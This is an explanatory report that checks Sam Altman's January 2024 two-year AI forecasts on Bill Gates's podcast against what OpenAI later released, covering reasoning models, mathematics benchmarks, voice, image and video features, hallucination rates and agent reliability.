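# Sam Altman's Two-Year AI Forecasts on Bill Gates's Podcast (January 2024) and How They Turned Out

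## What did Altman predict, and when did the two years end?

On 11 January 2024, Bill Gates released an episode of his podcast *Unconfuse Me* with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Early in the half-hour conversation, Gates asked what the key milestones of the next two years would be. Altman named models that handle speech, images and eventually video; better reasoning; more reliable answers; and a ChatGPT that people could customize and connect to their own email and calendar. He also talked about AI that might run a company, intelligence at almost no cost and machines smarter than people, but he tied none of that to the two years. The two years have now ended by any count, so readers can compare his list with what OpenAI released.

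OpenAI had opened ChatGPT to the public in November 2022. By the time of the interview, its best version ran on GPT-4, a large language model that OpenAI had released in March 2023 and that subscribers could use for $20 a month. Such a model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. GPT-4 wrote good prose and useful code, but it made mistakes in longer calculations and produced false statements in a confident tone.

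Gates was not a neutral interviewer. He had worked with OpenAI since 2016, according to Fortune (2023), and Microsoft had since put $13 billion into the company. He no longer ran Microsoft but still advised it, as The Decoder noted in *Bill Gates does not expect GPT-5 to be much better than GPT-4*. The conversation was friendly, and Gates never asked for a number, a probability or a test. In the comments on *Bill Gates Interviews Sam Altman, Who Predicts Fastest Tech Revolution 'By Far'*, on the technology site Slashdot, one reader wanted a journalist who would do more than "lob softballs", and another thought the two men hadn't really said anything. The second complaint is too harsh but partly fair, as the wording of Altman's answer shows.

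### The answer

The full English transcript follows a Chinese translation in Wallstreetcn's *比尔·盖茨对话OpenAI Altman*, and the long extract on Slashdot matches it wherever the two overlap.

Altman started with multimodality, a model's ability to take in or produce speech, images or video as well as text. Gates asked if that meant speech in and speech out. Altman replied, "Speech in, speech out. Images. Eventually video." He added that OpenAI had already launched images and audio and would be able to push them much further. The word "eventually" leaves it unclear whether he expected video within the two years.

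Altman then said that "maybe the most important areas of progress will be around reasoning ability," and that GPT-4 could reason "in only extremely limited ways." He didn't define reasoning, but the discussion that followed was about spending more computation on hard mathematics than on easy words, which suggests he meant working through problems with many steps. He named reliability next, saying that GPT-4 would probably give at least one good answer if asked the same question 10,000 times, and that users would like to get that answer every time.

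Altman discussed the last two items together. People wanted different styles and different "sets of assumptions" from GPT-4, and Altman said, "We'll make all that possible." He also wanted the model to connect to outside sources and use a person's own data, such as "your email, your calendar, how you like appointments booked".

Altman committed to surprisingly little in most of his five claims. He mostly said that things would be *important*, which could be true of reasoning even if nobody made much progress on it. He made two firm commitments, to push speech and images further and to make customization possible. Still, he was answering a question about milestones, and a listener would have taken him to mean that OpenAI expected some progress on all five.

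The list does not include agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps, using tools, with little human direction. Later in the conversation, Altman mentioned "a little agent" that writes a whole program, but he gave no date for it.

### When the clock started

Gates recorded the interview some time before he released it, and neither man gives the date, but the evidence places it between 25 September and 17 November 2023. On 25 September, OpenAI announced voice and image input in *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak* (2023) and said that paying users would get both over the following two weeks. Altman speaks of that launch as done and of the public's response as "much stronger" than OpenAI had expected, so the recording was probably made at least a couple of weeks after the announcement. On 17 November, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, who returned a few days later. Gates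 says in his introduction that the dismissal happened "a little while" after the recording, and Axios, in *Even Bill Gates was surprised by ChatGPT*, also puts the recording before the dismissal. The short catch-up call that opens the episode is from after Altman's return.

Other clues make October 2023 the best guess for the recording date, though the evidence is rather thin. Altman mentions a trip around the world "this year", which he made in 2023. Gates recalls a session with about 30 senators, probably the Senate's AI forum of 13 September. On 6 November OpenAI introduced GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users set up for their own purposes. Altman doesn't mention them when he discusses customization, which would be strange if he had just launched them, so the recording may predate the launch.

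The two years end between 25 September and 17 November 2025 if counted from the recording, or on 11 January 2026 if counted from publication. The first count is closer to what Gates asked, though the second is closer to what the audience heard. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Changelog*, which records when developers got access to each model; ChatGPT users sometimes got access on a different day.

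| Release | Date | Two years from recording | Two years from publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | inside | inside |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | inside | inside |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | inside | inside |
| o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | inside | inside |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | inside | inside |
| GPT-5 Pro, Sora 2 (video) | 6 October 2025 | depends on the recording day | inside |
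| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | probably outside | inside |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | outside | inside |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | outside | outside |

This report uses the later date, 11 January 2026, as the cut-off. The choice has a limited effect because the big releases fall inside both windows. A claim that came true only with GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2 counts as a success here, but would probably be a near miss under the earlier date.

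Anything after that shows how things went later but does not count towards the two-year verdict. This excludes several OpenAI models, which would otherwise credit Altman's forecast with progress made after the two years had ended. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July, and Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* dates GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol to 18 November.

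### What the press added

Several news sites made the interview sound more exciting than it was. Windows Central ran the headline *OpenAI's Sam Altman and Bill Gates talk about GPT-5, AGI superintelligence*, but neither "GPT-5" nor "superintelligence" appears in the transcript. The two men did discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Altman also expected "things that are smarter than us", so only the product name was invented.

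Tom's Guide, in *ChatGPT will have video functionality and more accuracy in future versions*, presented Altman's two-year answer as a list of features for GPT-5, namely better reasoning, better accuracy and video. Altman had not tied any of these to a particular model. In early November 2023, as The Decoder reported in *Here's what users want from ChatGPT in 2024*, he was still saying that OpenAI had "a lot" to figure out before it could train GPT-5. Scoring the forecast by the Tom's Guide version would require GPT-5 alone to deliver everything, whereas any release within the two years can count under Altman's own words.

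The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says rapid impact of AI on the job* says Altman expects a deeper understanding of the models' inner workings within five years, but it was Gates who gave that date, saying, "I'm pretty sure, within the next five years, we'll understand it." Altman answered "A hundred percent" and went on to discuss how science often catches up with discoveries made by trial and error. It is unclear whether he was agreeing to the five years or to the general idea, and either way the claim is not one of his two-year predictions. The same article also leaves multimodality out of its summary of the two-year answer, although Altman named it first.

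### Forecast or company plan?

Altman was partly predicting what his own company would release. He could see OpenAI's projects and had a large say in which ones got money and staff, so some of his predictions were closer to announcements.

OpenAI was already selling speech and image features. Customization was well under way by the time the episode came out, with GPTs available to subscribers. OpenAI had made less progress on using personal data, but Altman needed no special insight to see that ChatGPT would have to follow its competitors. Tom's Guide pointed out that Microsoft had already tied its Copilot assistant to its office software and that Google had linked its chatbot Bard to Workspace, where people keep their mail and documents.

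Users were asking for much of this too. On 23 December 2023, between the recording and the release, Altman posted a list of twelve common requests for the coming year, which IANS reproduced in *From AGI to GPT-5, this is what ChatGPT users want*. It included better reasoning, a better voice mode, video and personalization, along with GPT-5, higher usage limits and AGI, for which he asked "a little patience please". The list was a digest of replies to a question he had asked users on X, though people sometimes treat it as OpenAI's roadmap. He did say that he hoped to deliver as much of it as possible. The list doesn't include reliability as such, or access to email and calendars, so on those two at least he was not just repeating the replies.

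Reasoning is the hard case because the direction was already public. OpenAI had been publishing research on it for some time. Understanding AI's article *The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI's Q\* project* describes a method in which one model wrote 100 worked solutions to a school mathematics problem and a second model picked the one it rated highest. A May 2023 paper extended the work to harder problems.

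There may also have been something that wasn't public. In *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023), Reuters reported that staff had written to the board about a powerful discovery, and that some at OpenAI saw a possible breakthrough in a project called Q\* (pronounced Q-star). One anonymous source said that the model solved mathematics at grade-school level. Even that would be notable, because a mathematics problem has one right answer, and a model that reaches it reliably is doing more than producing plausible text. Reuters could not verify what Q\* could do, but several sources confirmed that OpenAI had merged two groups into an "AI scientist" team, and one source said that the team was working on better reasoning.

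It is unclear how much of this Altman knew when he spoke to Gates. On 16 November he told a summit in San Francisco that he had been in the room for a major advance "just in the last couple weeks". If he meant Q\*, which nobody has shown, the result may well have come after the recording. The earlier papers came before it, and the team probably did too. His remark about reasoning was an informed prediction about research already in progress, whose outcome was still uncertain.

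### Gates's opposite bet

In October 2023, perhaps within days of the recording, Gates told the German newspaper Handelsblatt that there were many reasons to think GPT technology had reached a plateau. According to The Decoder, he was aware that "many good people" at OpenAI, including Altman, were convinced that GPT-5 would be significantly better than GPT-4. Gates doubted it but said he might be wrong. He measured big improvements against the leap from GPT-2 to GPT-4, a very demanding standard.

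Gates thought that developers could make AI cheaper and more reliable within two to five years, so on reliability he and Altman differed mostly about how soon it would improve. Their main disagreement was over whether the models would become much more capable. Gates had a poor record on that question, as he freely admitted. He had doubted that OpenAI's approach would scale without explicit symbolic logic, and ChatGPT had surprised him.

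After GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, Woznicki revived Gates's forecast as a prophecy in *Bill Gates already said 2 years ago that ChatGPT-5 wouldn't be a revolution*. Gates had changed his view by 9 January 2026, two days before the later window closed, when he wrote in his annual letter that advances in AI "will not plateau before exceeding human levels", as GeekWire reported in *Bill Gates says there's no upper limit on AI*. The change gives some indication of how those two years looked to an informed sceptic, though it doesn't settle whether he was right about GPT-5.

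### What would count as success

Altman gave no thresholds, so any choice of them is open to argument. The fairest baseline is ChatGPT as it was in autumn 2023, with his complaints about GPT-4 as the guide to what needed fixing.

Speech and image features already existed when Altman made the forecast, so their existence alone doesn't count as success. In the voice feature of September 2023, one program turned the user's speech into text, the language model wrote a reply, and another program read the reply aloud. Success means a clear advance on that in a product the public can use, and a comparable advance in reading and making images. Video should count in his favour if it arrived in time, but only lightly against him if it didn't, because he said it would come "eventually".

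Reasoning needs a stricter test than the other areas. To show that their reasoning was no longer "extremely limited", OpenAI's models would have to solve, within the two years, many-step problems with checkable answers that GPT-4 mostly failed. A few extra points on an exam would not be enough. Since Altman called reasoning "maybe the most important" area, it should also have changed more than the others.

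Taken literally, no system will meet the standard of giving the best of 10,000 answers every time. Altman's other phrase, "increase in reliability", is so weak that almost any new model would satisfy it. A usable test between the two is whether a model gives a good answer on a single try much more often than GPT-4 did, gives it again when asked again, and states fewer falsehoods.

The customization forecast is the easiest to meet. Users should be able to set a style and a set of assumptions that the model follows in later conversations. The personal data forecast leaves less room for interpretation, because a subscriber either can connect an email account and a calendar or can't. But Altman also wanted the model to take into account how its user likes appointments booked, so reading the calendar would earn half the credit. For the other half, ChatGPT must learn such preferences and act on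 them.

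## Did OpenAI's models get better at reasoning, speech and video?

After Altman listed his milestones, Gates described what he thought GPT-4 lacked. He said the model did essentially the same multiplications for every new word, whereas a hard equation might need an arbitrary number of steps. Altman replied that "at a minimum, it seems like we need some sort of adaptive compute", meaning more computation for hard questions than for easy ones. According to Wallstreetcn's transcript, Gates then said that working on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous and then unsolved math problem, took "the same compute as saying, 'The.'" Altman agreed that OpenAI had to fix this and added that it might need "much more sophisticated things beyond it".

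The complaint was accurate. GPT-4 passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, so a token in the middle of a proof takes about as much computation as "The". Such a model can only use more computation on a problem by writing more tokens. Researchers already knew in 2023 that models did better when they wrote out their reasoning, but GPT-4 rarely did so at length or caught its own mistakes.

### How o1 and GPT-5 spend more on hard questions

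OpenAI released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, on 12 September 2024, about eleven months after the recording. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) outlines the method. Before it answers, o1 writes a long chain of thought, which OpenAI hides from the user and replaces with a summary. OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes the kinds of chains that earn a reward more likely. For a mathematics problem, the obvious reward is for a correct final answer, though OpenAI didn't publish exactly what it rewarded. Through this training, o1 learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and drop an approach that wasn't working.

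o1's accuracy on a mathematics exam rose with the amount of reinforcement learning in its training and with the computing time it used to answer each question. The second finding mattered more for Altman's forecast, because it meant OpenAI could get better answers to hard questions without first training a bigger model. Each further gain required multiplying the computation rather than adding a bit more, as OpenAI's logarithmic plots showed.

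As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, o1 still uses about the same amount of computation for each token, which is what Altman had complained about. But it varies how many tokens it writes before it answers. For the user, the effect is much the same as varying the computation per token, and the method is simpler than the "control logic" Gates had in mind.

Users still had to decide which questions needed a reasoning model and pick it from a menu. GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, was meant to make that choice for them. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them. The router's choice depends on the type of conversation, how complex the question is, whether the answer needs tools, and any explicit request such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on signals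 from real use, including when users switched models by hand. The reasoning model also outperformed its predecessor, o3, with 50–80% fewer output tokens.

The router broke on launch day, and Altman admitted that this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Still, it gave reasoning to many people who had never picked it from the menu. Altman said a few days later that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. In December 2025, Wired reported that OpenAI had withdrawn automatic routing from free users, who again had to select the slower model themselves. Adaptive compute therefore worked well before the two-year window closed, but the automatic choice of when to use it was less reliable.

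### How much better the answers got

Two tests allow a fairly direct comparison. AIME is a 15-question exam for strong American high-school math students, and every answer is a whole number, so lucky guesses are rare. GPQA Diamond consists of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that specialists wrote to be hard to answer even with a search engine. The table gives OpenAI's results for single attempts without tools.

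| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 12% | – | 51% |
| o1 (2024) | 74% | 79% | 77% |
| o3 (April 2025) | 92% | 89% | 83% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | – | 95% | 88% (GPT-5 pro) |

GPT-4o is a generous baseline, since it came out months after Altman spoke. The GPQA paper reported in November 2023 that its best GPT-4 set-up answered 39% of the full question set, where blind guessing would get 25%. The AIME result is more impressive, and is the kind of improvement Altman's forecast required. Within four months, OpenAI went from a model that solved fewer than two problems in fifteen to one that solved eleven.

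Progress on ARC-AGI was less steady. In these puzzles the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize, which runs the test, found "only modest scores" for o1 and asked why they were so far below its exam results. In December 2024 a preview of o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation, compared with about 5% for GPT-4o. But OpenAI never sold that version, and the o3 that customers got in April 2025 scored 53% at its medium setting. GPT-5.2 Pro beat the preview in December 2025, a month before the two-year window ended, with a score of 90.5%. It cost about $12 a puzzle, against an estimated $4,500 for the preview's best run.

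In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the top contest for high-school students. It scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the cut-off for a gold medal. The model worked under the contestants' time limits, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language for three former medallists to grade. Olympiad proofs are a harder test than AIME because the whole argument has to be correct. Google DeepMind reached the same score. The public couldn't use OpenAI's model at the time, so the result is better evidence of what OpenAI could do within Altman's two-year window than of what ChatGPT could do.

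The models improved more on some tasks than on others. When OpenAI showed its human trainers anonymous pairs of answers, they strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but OpenAI reported no such preference on some writing and language tasks. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* found a similar pattern in a model from Anthropic, a rival laboratory. It estimated how much extra training computation would have produced the same improvement as reasoning, and the figure was four times as high on AIME-style mathematics as on GPQA. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, which would explain much of the difference.

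### Is it really reasoning?

In June 2025, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which many readers took as proof that reasoning models only imitate reasoning. The researchers tested models on puzzles whose difficulty they could gradually increase, such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on easy versions, and reasoning models did better at medium difficulty. On the hardest versions, both kinds scored close to zero. As the puzzles approached the difficulty at which the reasoning models failed, those models wrote less, although they had plenty of room left. Giving them the solution procedure didn't help much.

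Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a paper that began partly as a joke but made some serious points. A Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs takes 32,767 moves, and the test required the models to write out all of them, which exceeded their output limits. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, but the Apple team had still marked models down for not solving them. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that would print the Tower of Hanoi moves, the models he tried could write one.

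The reply explains only part of the finding, because output limits can't account for the models' failures on shorter puzzles. Nor can they explain why the models stopped reasoning early on problems that needed more of it, which is a real weakness in adaptive compute. But the experiment shows that the models were unreliable at carrying out long procedures, and people are too, though nobody concludes from this that people can't reason. How the models reach their answers also matters less for Altman's forecast, because he complained about what GPT-4 could do, and OpenAI's later models solved new problems that GPT-4 could not.

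### After the window: Navier–Stokes and Riemann

The mathematical results of autumn 2026 went far beyond school exams, but they came too late to count towards the forecast. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The proof shows that it can, even when the fluid starts at rest and the force pushing it is smooth.

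OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a group of about 10,000 agents, all running on an unreleased model, that reached the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens (the word "The" is one token). GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said the computation cost several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

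OpenAI's researchers guided the agents' work. They first set agents on a related problem, and when about 100 of them solved it in some 50 hours, the researchers moved the others to Navier–Stokes and gave them the result. They also pooled the best ideas from separate groups. The strategy drew heavily on the work of two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, as Quanta Magazine explains. In a dispute over credit, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University alleged that OpenAI had heard about his progress with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and adopted their method, Scientific American reported. OpenAI says that neither its staff nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication.

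Ten weeks later, a competitor's model helped solve the problem Gates had used as his example. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced that he and Claude, Anthropic's model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. He published 17 million lines of Lean but no ordinary paper, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). Independent mathematicians had checked the proof by the next day. One of them reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that a second, separately written checker also found no errors. By 25 November, Anthropic staff and Claude had cut the proof to about 76,000 lines.

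Earlier in the year, an unreleased Claude had been told more or less to "do the Riemann hypothesis" and failed, although Anthropic reports that it raised the proven minimum share of the zeta function's relevant zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a letter in which Alpöge describes the successful attempt. He writes that he chose the two ideas to combine and found the right setting for them, and that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline starts with a result that OpenAI had announced on 6 October, so Altman's company played a small part.

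The proof is also relevant to whether models only imitate. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) lists a post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson whose title credits "the stochastic parrots", a critics' name for models that merely recombine their training text. Claude could not have copied this proof, because no text contained it. Gates suspected in 2023 that the technology had reached a plateau, which now looks very wrong, at least in mathematics.

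### Speech and images

ChatGPT's 2023 voice feature ran three programs in sequence, which was slow. With GPT-4 as the middle program, users waited 5.4 seconds on average for a reply. Converting speech to text also removed tone of voice, laughter and background sounds, so the language model never received them.

GPT-4o, which OpenAI presented on 13 May 2024, replaced the chain of models with a single model that takes in and produces sound directly. It answered in 0.32 seconds on average and 0.23 at best, about as fast as people do in conversation. OpenAI promised subscribers the new voice mode within weeks, then postponed it in June to work on safety and capacity. A small group got it on 30 July. OpenAI began releasing it to the rest of the Plus subscribers, under the name Advanced Voice, on 24 September, four months after the presentation, though much of Europe had to wait longer. Altman's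 promise to push speech "much further" came true more than a year before his two years were up.

The models also got better at reading images, though less dramatically. On MMMU, a test of college-level questions about charts, diagrams and other pictures, the GPT-4 of autumn 2023 scored 56%. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-4o reached 69%, o1 78% and GPT-5 84%. Since October 2023, ChatGPT had made images with a separate model, DALL·E 3, which often garbled written words. On 25 March 2025, OpenAI let GPT-4o make images itself, and it was far better at lettering and at changing one detail without altering the rest. Users made more than 700 million images in the first week.

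OpenAI kept working on speech after the window closed. Advanced Voice took turns with the user, but GPT-Live, which reached ChatGPT in July 2026, can listen and talk at the same time, as Sweezy (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-Live Lets ChatGPT Listen And Talk At The Same Time*. OpenAI opened it to outside developers on 10 September. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* says it can hand harder reasoning to other models, so spoken questions no longer have to get quick, shallow answers. OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT's voice again on 23 September, according to Hall (2026) in *OpenAI just upgraded ChatGPT Voice in three ways*.

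### Video

"Eventually video" could mean understanding video or generating it. Altman probably meant understanding, at least in part, because later in the interview he talked about giving robots the models' future ability to understand video.

Video understanding arrived in a limited form. OpenAI showed GPT-4o responding to a live camera in May 2024, and subscribers got the feature on 12 December. They could point a phone at a half-built shelf, for example, and talk to ChatGPT about it. Developers who wanted GPT-4o to analyse a recorded clip had to cut it into still frames and send those. OpenAI listed video among the things GPT-5 could reason about, but understanding long recordings did not become a main feature of ChatGPT within the two years.

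Video generation moved faster. OpenAI previewed Sora on 15 February 2024, five weeks after the podcast came out, with clips of up to a minute. The version that paying users received on 9 December was limited to 20 seconds. Sora 2 followed on 30 September 2025 with matching dialogue and sound effects, plus a social app that was at first open by invitation in the United States and Canada. Altman's least definite promise had come true for both making and understanding video, though more fully for making it, even if the two years are counted from the podcast's recording rather than its release.

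In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close the Sora app and later end developers' access, as it shifted its attention and computing power to coding and office work. By late 2026 speech had become a central part of ChatGPT, but OpenAI had largely left the video business.

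## Did ChatGPT become reliable, and does it know its user?

In his remark about 10,000 answers, Altman described two problems with GPT-4. Its good answers were too rare, and, as he adds in Wallstreetcn's transcript, the model "doesn't always know which one" is good. He exaggerated how rare they were, since GPT-4 answered plenty of everyday questions well on the first try. But it was poor at telling its good answers from its bad ones. OpenAI could therefore try to pick out the good answer among many, or train a model to give good answers more often.

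### What repeated tries can do

Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and suppose that each attempt is independent of the others. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the chance that every one of them succeeds is

pass^k = p^k

If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a good answer, then 10,000 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one, and about 30,000 give a 95% chance. That is fine for someone who can check the answers and needs only one. Someone who uses an assistant every day cares more about pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, which is a much stricter measure. A model that does a task correctly 95% of the time has only a 66% chance of getting it right eight times in a row.

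Questions vary in difficulty, so putting an average score into these formulas can mislead. In December 2024, OpenAI launched o1 pro mode, a version of o1 that used more computation and came with a $200-a-month subscription. Besides the usual scores, OpenAI reported the share of questions each model got right in all four of four attempts. On the 2024 AIME mathematics exam, o1-preview fell from 50% to 37% under this stricter rule, o1 from 78% to 67%, and o1 pro mode from 86% to 80%. If o1 had had a 78% chance on every question, it would have scored only 37% under the stricter rule. It scored higher because it mostly solved the same questions each time, which is the consistency Altman wanted.

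The same unevenness limits what retries can achieve. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from July 2026, solved 56% of the tasks in one attempt and 69% within four. If it had had a 56% chance on every task at each attempt, it would have solved 96% within four, so many of the tasks were beyond it. The GPT-6 Astra model, released that September, solved 88% in one attempt and 99% within four.

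### Picking the best answer

A verifier is anything that can tell a good answer from a bad one, such as a test suite or a scoring model. OpenAI had already tested the method before Altman spoke of 10,000 answers. *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a May 2023 OpenAI paper by Lightman and colleagues, used a scoring model to choose among 1,860 solutions that a model based on GPT-4 had generated for each of 500 mathematics problems. The chosen solution was right 78% of the time when the scoring model was trained on human judgements of each step, and 72% when it was trained only on whether the final answer was correct. Taking the most common answer gave 70%.

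A year later, OpenAI ran a test with almost exactly his number of attempts. It gave a version of o1 with extra training in programming the six problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. The model first worked under the contestants' limits of ten hours in total and 50 submissions per problem. It wrote many candidate programs, and OpenAI's system picked 50 for each problem using the public test cases, tests the model had written, and a scoring model. It scored 213 points out of 600, about the middle of the human field. Picking the 50 at random would have earned 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, the score rose to 362, just above the gold-medal threshold.

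In the last case, the contest's grader selected the programs, and it makes no mistakes about which ones pass. The gap between 213 and 362 roughly measures how many good programs a better verifier could have found. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that o3 had scored 396 on the same problems with 50 submissions and a much simpler way of choosing them. o3 sometimes wrote a slow, simple program to check the output of its faster one, so some of the checking now happened within a single attempt.

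OpenAI has also sold a product that runs work in parallel. GPT-5 Pro is the GPT-5 reasoning model with a setting that the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes as "parallel test time compute", though it doesn't explain how the system combines the results. The approach works best where answers are easy to check. A letter of condolence or advice about changing jobs can't be checked with a test suite, so users mostly depend on the first answer being good.

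### Making good answers more common

The alternative is to raise p, as reinforcement learning did for o1. But did o1 solve problems its underlying model never could, or did it just find the right answers sooner?

Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one or a few tries, but the untrained versions, called base models, solved more when each had many. The base models could also already produce the lines of reasoning that the trained models used.

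For example, suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and a harder one 2% of the time, and training raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero. The average success rate on a single try rises from 16% to 45%. But with 256 tries at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model could solve only the easier one.

When a model gets many tries at a problem, lucky guesses can inflate its score. AIME answers run from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right one 63% of the time. Yue and colleagues checked some of the base models' solutions by hand and found valid reasoning, so guessing doesn't fully explain the results. The researchers couldn't test OpenAI's models because OpenAI doesn't release the base versions.

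Researchers still disagree about how general the result is. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training can give a model abilities its base model lacks if the problems come in a suitable order. This is plausible because a model earns no reward from a problem it never solves, but easier problems can teach it skills it needs for harder ones.

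The dispute matters less for Altman's forecast than it seems to. He wanted the best of 10,000 answers each time. If reinforcement learning only made rare good answers more common, that would be very close to what he asked for, though it would disappoint people hoping for new abilities.

### Does ChatGPT make fewer things up?

Progress in reducing hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact, was much less steady than progress in mathematics. On PersonQA, OpenAI's test of facts about public figures, o1 hallucinated on 16% of questions, o3 on 33% and the smaller o4-mini on 48%. OpenAI attributed o3's higher rate to the model making more claims overall, which meant more correct claims as well as more false ones.

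A model's performance on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, depends heavily on how often it leaves questions unanswered. These are OpenAI's results without web access, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 4% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5, reasoning | 55% | 40% | 5% |
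| GPT-5 mini, reasoning | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The two small models answered questions correctly at about the same low rate. o4-mini guessed almost every time, while GPT-5 mini declined to answer about half the questions and made roughly a third as many errors. The full GPT-5 was only slightly better than o3.

Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training would produce errors even if the training text contained none. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The researchers asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

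Later training could teach models to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage it. They give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a wild guess has a better expected score than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues suggest deducting points for errors and telling the model the rule in advance. If a wrong answer loses three points, a guess with probability p of being right earns p − 3(1 − p) on average, so guessing beats "I don't know" only when p is above 75%. The table is consistent with this argument, since a test that scored only correct answers would rank o4-mini above GPT-5 mini.

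ChatGPT did better in conditions closer to normal use, where it can search the web. On prompts representative of real conversations, OpenAI found 44% fewer responses with a major factual error from GPT-5's fast model than from GPT-4o, and 78% fewer from GPT-5's reasoning model than from o3. A language model did the grading, and human checkers agreed with it on 75% of claims, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution. The improvement was still large, and it came five months before the two-year window closed. According to later OpenAI figures reported by Aigazine, the share of responses with a major error rose from 7.3% for GPT-5's reasoning model to 8.8% for GPT-5.1, then fell to 5.8% for GPT-5.2.

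Reliability continued to improve in 2026, after the two-year forecast period had ended. *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna* (van Weelie, 2026) reports that in August an updated GPT-5.6 Sol gave about 68% fewer responses with a factual error than GPT-5.5 Instant, by OpenAI's measurement. OpenAI also reports a rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra on an internal hallucination benchmark, compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That benchmark appears to cover false claims about the model's own abilities, so it is weak evidence about factual errors such as wrong birthdays.

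### Long tasks and honest reports

Reliability is harder for agents because small errors add up. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and can't recover from a mistake, has a 37% chance of finishing 100 steps. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures software tasks by how long they take a skilled person, then finds the length at which a model's success rate drops to a given level. GPT-4 succeeded half the time on tasks of about five minutes, and GPT-5 did so on tasks of 2 hours 17 minutes. At an 80% success rate, which few employers would accept from a person, GPT-5 managed only about 25 minutes. That is still well above GPT-4's five minutes at 50%.

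Princeton researchers found in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) that recent gains in AI agents' capability had brought only small gains in reliability. They defined reliability by whether an agent behaves the same way on repeated runs, copes when conditions change, and can recognize when it is likely to fail, and by how much damage its failures do. The finding counts against Altman's forecast, although he was talking about answers to questions rather than agents.

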